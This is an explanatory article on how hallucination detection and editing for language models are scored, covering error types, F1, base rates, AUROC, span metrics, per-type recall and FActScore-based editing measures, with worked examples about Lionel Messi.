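# Detecting and editing hallucinations: how each task is scored and what a yes-or-no score can hide

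## What detection and editing each ask of a system

Some of the statements that large language models write are false or have no evidence behind them. Researchers call these hallucinations. Hallucination detection means deciding whether a text contains one and, in more demanding versions, where it is and what kind of error it is. Hallucination editing means changing or removing the faulty words so that the passage becomes accurate. Papers on clinical notes call this correction. Many systems that do either task are themselves language models, some with a search tool that fetches documents to check against.

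Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, illustrate detection and editing with a two-sentence passage about the footballer Lionel Messi. The first sentence is "Messi is a soccer player in Barcelona." The second credits him with a 2017 film, "The Messi Diaries". The city is wrong, because Messi now captains Inter Miami, and the film does not exist. A checker could return any of four outputs for this passage.

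| Output | What it looks like for the Messi passage |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | Yes, the passage contains a hallucination |
| Marked words | "Barcelona"; the whole second sentence |
| Named error types | "Barcelona" is a wrong entity; the second sentence is invented |
| Repaired text | "Messi is a soccer player in Miami." |

Giving only the flag is binary detection. Fine-grained detection names the error types and, in some tests, also marks the words involved, with each marked stretch usually called a span. The last row is editing. A checker that caught only the film and missed the wrong city would still get the first row right, even though half of the second would be missing. The last row also requires the word "Miami", which none of the other rows contain.

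### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include statements that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, and this affects scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". Mishra and colleagues also count unconfirmed statements, such as the claim that Messi enjoys singing for his family when he is free. No web page settles whether he does, so the claim is a hallucination under their definition even if it is true. The wider definition suits tests of checkers, because a checker has only its evidence to go on. Under this definition, a hallucination is a statement in model-written text that is false or that the evidence used for checking does not support.

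Much then depends on what evidence the checker uses. When a model answers an open question, the checker compares the answer with world knowledge, which Mishra and colleagues define as the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant. When a model summarises a supplied document, the checker compares the summary only with that document. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a conflict with world knowledge a factuality hallucination, and a departure from the prompt or the supplied material a faithfulness hallucination.

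Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks, note that a sentence can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a newspaper article from Messi's Barcelona years. A sentence saying he plays in Barcelona is faithful to the article but false today, while one saying he plays in Miami is true but unfaithful. An editor that swaps one city for the other corrects the summary under one standard and introduces an error under the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every test contains, explicitly or implicitly, a reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Readers need to know both to interpret the score.

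### Passage, sentence, span or claim

A checker can judge a whole passage, a sentence, a span or a single claim, and the result for the Messi example depends on which it judges. The passage as a whole is faulty, and so are both of its sentences. It has two faulty spans, one a single word and the other a full sentence. It might be split into four claims: Messi is a soccer player; he plays in Barcelona; a 2017 film called "The Messi Diaries" exists; and he is known for it. Only the first is true, so the passage is 0% accurate by sentence and 25% accurate by claim.

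Deciding how to split a response into claims takes judgement. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides the 311 sentences of 94 model responses into 678 claims and describes the choices involved. A sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and that it therefore has no king can be treated as one false claim, or as one true claim and one false one. If the sentence is split, the second half can't be checked on its own until someone replaces "it" with "Canada".

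People who mark hallucinated spans can disagree about where each span starts and ends. In the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked the same model outputs, Belikova and Rykov found 6,280 pairs of markings that differed. In 22.3% of those pairs, one person had marked the same spots more narrowly than the other, though neither was obviously wrong. Mishra and colleagues also had people mark spans, but because such marks are subjective, they scored systems on whether they could tell if a sentence contained a given type of error. Even at the sentence level, agreement between their annotators was 75.1% on whether there was an error and 60.3% on its exact type.

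Error labels can be converted only from smaller units of text to larger ones. If a span is marked as wrong, the sentence and passage containing it are also faulty, but a faulty passage could have its error anywhere. An editor given only a yes-or-no flag must therefore still search the whole passage for the error.

### Six types of error and their repairs

Mishra and colleagues sort hallucinations into six types. The examples below are theirs, slightly trimmed.

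| Type | What is wrong | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A single name, date, place or similar item | Messi was born on June 12, 1987 | Swap in "June 24" |
| Relation | The link between two things, often a verb or preposition | Messi acquired PSG (the Paris football club) | Swap in "was acquired by" |
| Contradictory sentence | Evidence contradicts the statement as a whole | Messi was never captain of the Argentina team | Delete |
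| Invented | The statement concerns something that does not exist | Messi is known for his famous airplane kick | Delete or mark |
| Subjective | The statement is an opinion with no fact to check | Messi is the best soccer player in the world | Delete or mark |
| Unverifiable | The statement is factual, but no evidence found confirms or contradicts it | Messi enjoys singing songs for his family | Delete or mark |

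Only the first two types can normally be repaired by swapping a few words. The others usually call for deletion or a warning to the reader. Annotators therefore had to type in a replacement when they marked an entity or relation error, but list the ten web pages they had searched without success when they marked a statement as unverifiable. Unverifiable statements take more work because it is hard to imagine a single document that would prove a film was never made, whereas one good document is enough to correct Barcelona to Miami.

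The types are less distinct than they appear in the table. A contradictory sentence is defined as one that no phrase-level edit can fix, yet deleting "never" would fix the example. Subjective statements are a more serious problem because an opinion is not false. Wang and colleagues classed 16 of their 678 claims as opinions, did not check them, and kept such statements when they assembled the revised responses. Praise of Messi as the best player in the world is therefore an error in one benchmark and acceptable in another, so an editor that leaves it unchanged is correct under only one of them.

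### What an editor has to decide

After locating an error, an editor has to decide how to fix it. Wang and colleagues allow an editor to replace some words, delete some words, or delete the whole claim. Their annotators deleted 16 sentences. Twelve were completely wrong, including one claiming that Donald Trump was the second black president. The annotators deleted the other four because they could not find enough evidence for them, so some of those may have been true. A detector can simply report such a sentence as unsupported, but an editor has to weigh the risk of keeping a falsehood against the risk of deleting a fact.

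*Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) sets three requirements for a corrected sentence: it must be intelligible, it must be supported by the evidence, and it must address the original error. Given the claim that France is in South America, a system could write that France is a republic. That sentence is intelligible and easy to support with evidence, but it doesn't correct the error about France's location. The system should write that France is in Europe.

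*Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, given eight worked examples in its prompt, typically copied material from the evidence into the claim without correcting the error. Human judges scored the revised claims well on whether the evidence supported them, but lower on whether they corrected the error.

Some of the sentences an editing system receives contain no errors. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) criticises Thorne and Vlachos's setup for requiring changes even to claims that already agreed with the evidence, and adds the rule that a supported claim must be returned unchanged. Changing text that was already correct is called over-editing. Its counterpart in detection is the false alarm, which takes up a reader's time with an unnecessary check, whereas over-editing can introduce an error into a correct passage.

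### How the two tasks came together

Fact verification is the older task. Its best-known dataset, FEVER, appeared in 2018 and contains about 185,000 claims, each labeled as supported, refuted, or not enough information, with Wikipedia as the evidence. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* that FEVER does not record which part of a claim is wrong.

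FEVER could still be used to build a correction dataset, though. Its annotators had produced their claims by altering facts from Wikipedia, so the unaltered facts could serve as reference corrections. Thorne and Vlachos used these pairs to introduce the task of factual error correction, and released 65,000 claims. The claims were short sentences written by people, and the errors in them were deliberate.

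*Factcheck-Bench* followed in 2023, covering both detection and revision of responses by language models. A year later Mishra and colleagues published FavaBench, a set of about a thousand annotated responses from three models. They used one list of error types to define both tasks, but measured editing on a separate set of biographies. FavaBench's test passages are genuine model outputs that people marked by hand. Belikova and Rykov class it as synthetic, meaning that its errors were inserted deliberately, but that describes the training data for FAVA, the checker that Mishra and colleagues built.

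More recent benchmarks score the steps separately. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, which gives separate scores for noticing that a text contains an error, locating the wrong words, and correcting them. The correction score counts only the errors that the system had located. For almost all of the 14 models tested, the scores for locating and correcting errors were well below the score for noticing them. *ZINA* (2026) also pairs detection with editing for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

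### Precision, recall, F1 and base rate

Most detection results are reported as precision, recall and F1. For example, if four of ten test sentences contain an error, the base rate, or the share of test items with an error, is 40%. A cautious checker correctly flags two of the four. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 100%. Its recall, the share of real errors that it flags, is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. Here F1 is 67%, while the ordinary average is 75%.

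A checker that flags all ten sentences without reading them has a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% (the base rate), and an F1 of 57%. If eight of the ten sentences had contained errors, the same checker would have had an F1 of 89%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

The base rate also depends on whether sentences or whole passages are judged, because one bad sentence makes a whole passage faulty. Mishra and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses and 70.2% of those from Llama2-Chat 7B, a small open model from 2023. A detector that simply flagged every response would therefore have scored fairly well.

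Precision, recall and F1 in this form score only what a system flags as an error. A system that correctly flags "Barcelona" and replaces it with "Madrid" gets full credit on all three, whether or not "Madrid" is right.

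## How detection is scored and how a good score hides a weak category

A made-up example is enough to work through every common score. A yes-or-no detector checks 100 sentences from a language model's answers. Fifty are clean and fifty contain one error each: 40 have a wrong entity, 6 a wrong relation, and 4 an invented thing. The detector flags 38 of the entity errors, 3 of the relation errors and none of the invented things, along with 7 clean sentences.

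### Scoring the yes-or-no decision

All the yes-or-no scores come from four counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 41 true positives (TP) | 9 false negatives (FN) |
| Clean | 7 false positives (FP) | 43 true negatives (TN) |

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 41/48 = 0.85 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 41/50 = 0.82 |
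| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 82/98 = 0.84 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all sentences | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | ½ × (0.82 + 0.86) = 0.84 |

The F1 formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, simplified to a single fraction. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty sentences that the detector flags and the share of clean sentences that it doesn't flag. The last three scores agree here only because half of the sentences are faulty and the detector misses faulty sentences about as often as it flags clean ones.

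These formulas don't distinguish between error types. The nine missed sentences are 2 entity errors, 3 relation errors and all 4 invented things. A detector that missed nine entity errors and caught every other error would also have scored 0.84 on all three.

### The detector that always says yes

Before reading much into 0.84, it helps to know what a detector could score with no ability at all. Flagging every sentence gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, p, so:

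F1 = (2 × p × 1) / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

At a base rate of 50% this comes to 0.67, and at 67.5% it comes to 0.81.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that flagging everything is also the best strategy for a detector that can't tell sentences apart. If such a detector flags c sentences out of n, of which a are faulty, its expected F1 is 2cb / (a + c), where b = a/n is the base rate. This rises with every extra flag. The example detector flags 48 of the 100 sentences. Flagging that many at random would give an expected F1 of 0.49, while flagging all 100 would give 0.67. Tuning a weak detector to maximise F1 is therefore likely to make it flag far too much.

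Only the base rate changes in the next table. The example detector still has a recall of 0.82 and wrongly flags 14% of clean sentences.

| Base rate | F1 of the detector | F1 of always saying yes | Balanced accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 67.5% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The detector gets its highest F1 in the last row, where it does worse than flagging everything. Its balanced accuracy is the same in every row, and flagging everything scores 0.5 on that measure at any base rate. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) uses balanced accuracy for a similar reason, because its test data had unequal numbers of accurate and inaccurate summaries.

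Some test sets have extreme base rates. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) puts nine human-marked test sets into one format. In one set of summaries, 91% of the responses contain an error, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.95. PsiloQA, a small detector trained on synthetic data, got its best sentence-level score on that set, and Huang and Lane found that it flags nearly everything. They also scored detectors word by word. On two tasks where only about 4% to 5% of words are wrong, flagging every word would give an F1 of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, and PsiloQA scored 0.07 and 0.09.

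### What AUROC and span overlap add

Many detectors give each sentence a number, such as the probability that it is wrong, and users choose a threshold above which sentences are flagged. F1 and balanced accuracy depend on that threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sentence gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC helps distinguish a detector that ranks sentences badly from one that ranks them well but has a badly chosen threshold.

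The overall AUROC can hide a weak category because it averages over faulty sentences, so the common error types dominate. Suppose a detector's AUROC against clean sentences is 0.97 for entity errors, 0.75 for relation errors, and 0.50, no better than chance, for invented things. If these types make up 80%, 12% and 8% of the faulty sentences, the overall AUROC is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.50 ≈ 0.91.

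AUROC and F1 on whole responses also don't measure where the error is, as Belikova and Rykov point out. Span scores do this by comparing the characters the detector marked with those a person marked. One common span score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains this score in its description of the Mu-SHROOM competition.

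Suppose one of the 40 entity errors is "Messi was born on June 12, 1987", where the day is wrong. The annotator marks "June 12", which is 7 characters long, and the detector marks "June 12, 1987", which is 13. The detector's flag is usable, but its scores vary widely. Its IoU is 7/13, or 0.54, and its F1 over characters is 14/20, or 0.70. Its exact-match score is zero, because exact match gives credit only for identical boundaries.

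Belikova and Rykov measured how far apart these scores can be by scoring one human annotator's marks against the majority of the other annotators, as if the marks were a detector's output. On Mu-SHROOM's English test set, people scored 0.29 by exact match, 0.56 by IoU, and 0.65 by character F1. A detector with a span score of 0.55 might be close to human level or far from it, depending on the metric. Belikova and Rykov also propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to any mark that lies entirely inside the annotator's. In the Messi sentence, "12" alone would get full credit. So would the single character "1", as their check with one-character marks shows, but "June 12, 1987" would get none.

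Scores that add up words or characters across a test set give longer errors more weight. An invented sentence of twenty words counts as much as twenty wrong one-word city names. A detector that finds invented sentences but misses wrong names can therefore score well by this measure but poorly at the sentence level.

### Flag recall by type

Flag recall by type is the share of faulty sentences of each error type that the detector flagged, whatever its reason for flagging them. It can be calculated without changing the detector, by sorting the 50 faulty sentences by the type that human annotators gave them. In the example, flag recall is 38/40 = 95% for entity errors, 3/6 = 50% for relation errors, and 0/4 = 0% for invented things.

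Tang and colleagues measured how often yes-or-no detectors flagged different types of error in news summaries. One detector, for instance, flagged 69% of summaries with one type of error and 33% of those with another. They kept only summaries with a single type of error. Without that restriction, a flag on a sentence with both a wrong date and an invented film would count as a catch for both types, even if the detector had responded only to the date.

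Ordinary recall is the average of these figures, with each type weighted by its share of the errors:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.82

Invented things have a weight of 0.08, so missing all of them lowers recall by 8 points. If the detector had caught all four, its F1 would have risen from 0.84 to 0.88, a difference few readers of a results table would notice.

Because of these weights, an unchanged detector can get a very different score on another test set. Suppose a second set also has 50 faulty sentences and produces 7 false alarms, but its errors are 20 entity, 10 relation and 20 invented. With the same flag recall for each type, the detector catches 19, 5 and 0 of them. Recall falls to 0.48 and F1 to 0.59, which is below the 0.67 for always saying yes. If all 50 were entity errors, F1 would be 0.91. Balanced accuracy also falls under the second mix, from 0.84 to 0.67, because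 it corrects for the proportion of faulty to clean sentences but not for the mix of error types.

The mix of error types varies between models. Mishra and colleagues found that invented things made up 9.5% of the errors from Llama2-Chat 70B and 17.4% of those from the 7B version. The mix also depends on who annotates the errors. Tang and colleagues compared two projects that had annotated the same machine-written summaries and found very different proportions of error types, partly because the projects defined the types differently.

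*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains that recall for a class doesn't depend on how common the classes are, but precision does, and so does F1 because it is calculated partly from precision. Someone who expects many invented things in their own text can therefore reuse the recall figures, putting their own weights into the sum above to get a rough forecast. Opitz cautions that such projections are idealised. They assume that invented things in the new text are as hard to detect as those in the old.

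A yes-or-no detector has no precision by type, however, because its false alarms fall on clean sentences, which have no error type. Counting all 7 false alarms against each type would give a "precision" of 38/45 for entity errors, 3/10 for relation errors and 0/7 for invented things, but this figure would be low for a rare type even if the detector caught every case. Catching all 4 invented things, for example, would give only 4/11. The usable numbers are flag recall for each type and a single false-alarm rate for clean sentences, here 14%. Both are necessary, because a detector that always says yes has a flag recall of 100% on every type.

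### Missed errors and misnamed errors

Precision can be calculated for each type of error only if the detector has to name the type. Mishra and colleagues score this sentence by sentence. Precision for a type is the share of sentences given that label that do contain that type of error, and recall is the share of sentences with that type of error that the detector gives that label. They compute F1 for each of the six types and average the results.

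A per-type F1 falls when the detector misses an error, or when it flags the sentence but gives the wrong type. The example detector would show the second failure if it labeled every sentence it flagged as an entity error, including its 7 false alarms.

| Type | Errors | Flagged at all | Flagged under the right name | Flag recall | F1 for the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 40 | 38 | 38 | 95% | 0.86 |
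| Relation | 6 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Invented | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Flag recall shows that the detector flags half of the relation errors, although its F1 score makes it look equally useless on relation errors and invented things. A person checking the text would look at the three flagged sentences and probably see what was wrong, but would have no reason to look at the sentences with invented things.

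Each mislabeled error also counts twice. The three relation errors that the detector labeled as entity errors are misses for the relation type and false alarms for the entity type. Precision for the entity type is 38/48, or 0.79, and three of its ten false alarms are on sentences that do contain an error.

Naming the wrong error type still matters when the next step is a repair, because an entity label suggests swapping one name for another, which fixes neither a relation error nor an invented film. But the correct type is arguable in some cases. Mishra and colleagues' annotators often disagreed on the exact type, so even a careful human would lose points on the per-type score. Flag recall doesn't use the detector's label, but it does use the annotators' label to sort the sentences into types.

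Publishing separate scores for location and category makes failures of either kind visible. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition to find hallucinations in text from models that also process images. The organisers score location by intersection over union (IoU), ignoring the categories, and score category by correlating the detector's marks with the annotators' separately for each label. A system that did well on location but badly on category would be finding errors and mislabelling them.

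### Averaging over types

Per-type scores are awkward to rank systems by, so most papers reduce them to one number. The simple mean over types, or macro average, adds up the F1 scores and divides by the number of types. The pooled score, or micro average, adds up the underlying counts first:

simple mean = (F1 for type 1 + … + F1 for type n) / n

pooled F1 = 2 × ΣTP / (2 × ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

For the detector that calls everything an entity error, the simple mean is (0.86 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.29. The pooled score is 76/98 = 0.78, based on 38 correct labels, 10 wrong ones and 12 errors that never got their proper label. The binary F1 of the same output was 0.84.

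Counting "clean" as a category changes both averages. Every sentence then has exactly one true class and one predicted class, so pooled F1 equals accuracy (81/100 here), as Opitz proves. The simple mean rises from 0.29 to 0.43, only because the detector is fairly good at not flagging clean sentences.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name "macro F1" is used for two different formulas. The first is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, as above. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second is never lower than the first and can be higher by as much as 0.5. In their example, a classifier gets 200 items right out of 10,200. One class has perfect recall and 1% precision, and the other has perfect precision and 1% recall. The mean of the F1 scores is 0.02, which seems fair, but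 the second formula gives 0.50. The two formulas can also rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores.

Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from recent classification competitions in language processing and found that fewer than a quarter printed a formula. Almost three quarters gave no argument for their metric beyond a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

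The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked systems by the simple mean of their recall on the three classes. One of the two joint winners had a recall of 88% on one class and 51% on another. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was between 64% and 70% on every class. Opitz suggests that someone unsure which classes will turn up in practice might reasonably prefer the fifth-place system.

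A simple mean can also hide a weak category, though less thoroughly than a pooled score. A detector with flag recall of 95%, 50% and 0% on three error types has a simple mean of 48%, the same as a detector with 48% on every type. A geometric mean, which Opitz discusses for cases where every class matters, would be zero for the first detector and 48% for the second. Giving each type equal weight is also a judgement. Rare errors may be harmless, and the pooled figure is more useful to someone who wants to know how many mistakes the detector will miss in ordinary text. Opitz advises publishing more than one number and, when there are only a few classes, the recall for each. This is easy with three or six error types.

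### The same problem in medical imaging

In radiology, this is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for data in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. The larger subsets dominate accuracy, recall and AUROC, so poor performance on a smaller subset may not show in those scores.

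The first example is a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.994 and a recall of 98.1%. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by kind. Recall on the 38 subtle ones was 90.0%, so the model missed subtle fractures about five times as often as it missed fractures overall.

In the more worrying case, a published type of model detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who were the patients in danger because they were untreated. Four fifths of the positive test cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients doctors had already treated.

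Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such subsets. Experts can list the kinds of case in advance and label them all, as in a typology of hallucinations. Someone can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. Or an algorithm can group similar cases and compare error rates between groups. Simple clustering partly identified the chest-drain cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. Clustering did not produce a meaningful separation on another set of X-rays.

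Predefined categories can expose only the weaknesses that someone thought to check for. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) compared the usual breakdowns, such as by age and sex, with groups that an algorithm found in chest X-rays. Accuracy was around 90% for most of the algorithm's groups but below 60% for some, and the usual breakdowns had not exposed these weaker groups.

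A good score on one hallucination type could also hide a weakness within that type. The example detector's 95% on entity errors could mean that it caught every wrong city but missed the only two wrong dates. Reading the mistakes takes little effort for text, at least on this scale. Anyone who read the nine missed sentences would notice, even without a typology, that four of them were about things that don't exist.

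A good overall score can also hide weak performance on text from particular sources. A detector called RAGTruth had the highest overall word-level F1 of the systems Huang and Lane tested, at 0.52. It scored 0.87 on question answering from the dataset it was trained on, but 0.37 on open questions from other datasets.

### How many errors a rare type needs

Splitting a score into types means each number is based on fewer sentences. The example detector missed all four invented things, but four is a tiny sample. A detector with a true recall of r on invented things would miss four in a row with probability (1 − r)⁴. At r = 0.60 that is about 2.5%, the cut-off for one end of a two-sided 95% interval, so missing all four is compatible with a true recall of anything up to about 60%.

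| Type | Flagged | Flag recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Relation | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| Invented | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60% |

The test establishes that the detector is good at entity errors, but it provides almost no evidence about relation errors. It also can't show whether the detector flags invented sentences at a different rate from clean ones. The detector flags 14% of clean sentences, and at that rate it would leave all four invented sentences unflagged 55% of the time.

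Averages over types are noisy for the same reason. If the detector had caught one more invented thing, the simple mean of flag recall would have risen by 8 points, so a gap of that size between two systems could come from a single sentence. Catching one more entity error would have added less than 1 point.

The obvious remedy is to use more test items, but annotating them takes a lot of work. If the detector kept missing every invented thing, the test would need 35 of them to bring the upper limit on recall down to 10%. At 4 per 100 sentences, that means annotating 875 sentences. Estimating a recall near 50% to within 10 points either way takes about 100 errors of the relevant type. Relation errors made up 4.7% of the errors that Mishra and colleagues found in ChatGPT's answers, so collecting 100 of them would mean finding more than 2,000 errors in all. Each response took about ten minutes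 to annotate, and two people annotated each one.

Large collections can also have categories too small to score precisely. In the breakdown by Tang and colleagues, the groups ranged from 434 summaries down to 17. In the smallest group, four detectors based on ChatGPT each caught 16 of the 17, a recall of 94% with a confidence interval from 71% to nearly 100%.

Merging rare types helps only a little. In the example, the detector caught 3 of the 10 relation errors and invented things combined, with an interval from 7% to 65%, and the merged figure no longer shows that all three catches were relation errors. Test designers can instead insert as many errors of each type as they need into correct text, but these won't be errors that a model made by accident.

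## How edited text is scored

Suppose four editors revise a passage with seven supported claims and three false ones. The first corrects the false claims, the second deletes them, the third deletes everything except one true claim, and the fourth corrects the false claims but makes a true one false. Several of the usual metrics can't rank these editors, though most people could do so easily.

### The change in supported claims

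A simple way to score an editor is to compare the accuracy of the text before and after editing. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into short claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Mishra and colleagues score an editor by subtracting the original text's FActScore from the edited text's.

By this measure the first three editors all reach 100%. Min and colleagues point out that FActScore measures precision but not recall, so a text with fewer facts can score higher. By default, the code they released (Min 2023) penalizes short texts by multiplying the score of any text with n claims, where n is below 10, by exp(1 − 10/n).

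| Editor | Claims left | Supported share | Penalty factor | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 10 | 70% | 1 | 70% |
| Repairs all three | 10 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Deletes all three | 7 | 100% | 0.651 | 65% |
| Keeps one true claim | 1 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Repairs three, breaks one | 10 | 90% | 1 | 90% |

The penalty separates the four editors, but it ranks the one that deleted the false claims below no editing at all. It also separates them only because the passage is short. If the passage had 40 claims, 12 of them false, deleting those 12 would leave 28 and incur no penalty, so deletion would tie with repair again. The biographies that Min and colleagues had people check averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model. Anyone reporting a gain in FActScore should state whether the penalty was applied and how many claims were left after editing.

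An editor can also raise its score without checking anything, because cutting the last few sentences of every text would probably improve the average. Min and colleagues found that later parts of a biography were markedly less accurate than earlier parts for all three models they studied. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) likewise finds lower factual precision in longer answers, and calls for metrics that combine precision with coverage.

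Deleting a whole text can also raise the average score, because the code leaves out texts with no claims. If two long texts score 90% and 30%, their average is 60%, and deleting the worse one raises it to 90%. The code does print the share of texts that still contain claims, which would reveal the deletion.

Even a full-length text with a perfect score can mislead, because FActScore checks each claim separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%, but together the claims give readers a false impression.

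### Automatic graders and small corrections

A before-and-after comparison works only if the grader scores a text higher after someone corrects it. In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested whether metrics do this for summaries of everyday dialogues. They collected 4,000 summaries from four systems and had students correct the factual errors with as few changes as possible. About 40% of the summaries needed correcting, which provided pairs of original and corrected text for the test.

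They tried four metrics that were then common. FactCC and DAE are trained classifiers that estimate whether the source supports the summary. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers that the two texts give, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. The results for the 793 faulty summaries from one of the two dialogue collections, SAMSum, were:

| Metric | Corrected version higher | Tied | Faulty original higher |
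|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| DAE | 2% | 97% | 2% |
| QuestEval | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| BARTScore | 25% | 53% | 22% |

None of the four metrics scored the corrected summaries significantly higher, and QuestEval gave the faulty version the higher score more often than the corrected one. Results on DialogSum, the other collection, were similar, except that QuestEval was evenly split. An editor could therefore fix every error and show no gain on these metrics.

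These metrics date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers now often use large language models as judges instead. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) reports that its language-model critic matched or beat FactCC, DAE and a third metric, QAFactEval, in correlation with human judgement. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several studies in which such judges correlated with human judgement more strongly than any other method. But the review also cites evidence that these judges are much better at recognising faithful statements than unfaithful ones.

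That weakness shrinks the measured gain from editing. Suppose a judge catches only 60% of false claims and never flags a true one. On average, it would score the original ten-claim passage at 82% instead of 70%, so repairing all three errors would appear to raise the score by 18 points instead of 30.

FActScore's automatic versions, which also rely on language models, have a related problem. Human checkers gave biographies by ChatGPT a FActScore of 58.3% and those by PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. The two automatic versions that Min and colleagues recommend measured this 13.2-point gap as 7.2 and 2.9 points. This comparison is between two systems' texts rather than one text before and after editing, but an editor that consults search results might change a text in a similar direction.

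A judge whose scores correlate with human ratings across many summaries may still not raise its score when someone fixes one word. A better test would give the judge several versions of the same answer with known amounts of error. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) proposes this design, using a fully ordered set of answers to each question to check whether a metric's scores fall as the answers get worse.

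### Similarity to a reference correction

If a person has already corrected the text, a metric can compare the editor's version with theirs. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the two versions share. BERTScore compares words by their numerical representations in a language model, so "footballer" can partly match "soccer player". BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two texts. SARI also uses the original text. It scores the words that the editor added, kept and deleted, then averages the three scores.

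The next table gives scores for edits of the false sentence "Messi is a soccer player in Barcelona", where the reference correction replaces "Barcelona" with "Miami". ROUGE-1, which compares single words, is given as an F1 score. SARI normally includes sequences of up to four words, but here it also counts only single words to keep the arithmetic short, and its deletion score is zero if the editor deletes nothing.

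| Editor's output | ROUGE-1 | SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Messi is a soccer player in Barcelona (unchanged) | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Messi is a soccer player in Madrid | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Messi is a soccer player in Miami | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The footballer Messi plays in Miami | 0.46 | 0.37 |

ROUGE gives the unchanged error nearly twice the score of a correct paraphrase. SARI doesn't reward leaving the error unchanged, but it still scores the wrong city above the paraphrase. BERTScore and BLEURT should give the paraphrase more credit, though they can also give a wrong city a high score because the rest of the sentence is identical.

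The same thing happens with real corrections. Gao, Wan and colleagues compared the faulty summaries with the students' corrected versions using BLEU, another word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on SAMSum and 0.72 on DialogSum, so an editor that returned its input unchanged would look fairly successful. But they also note that ROUGE and SARI correlated strongly with human judgement in Thorne and Vlachos's tests, which used single-sentence claims.

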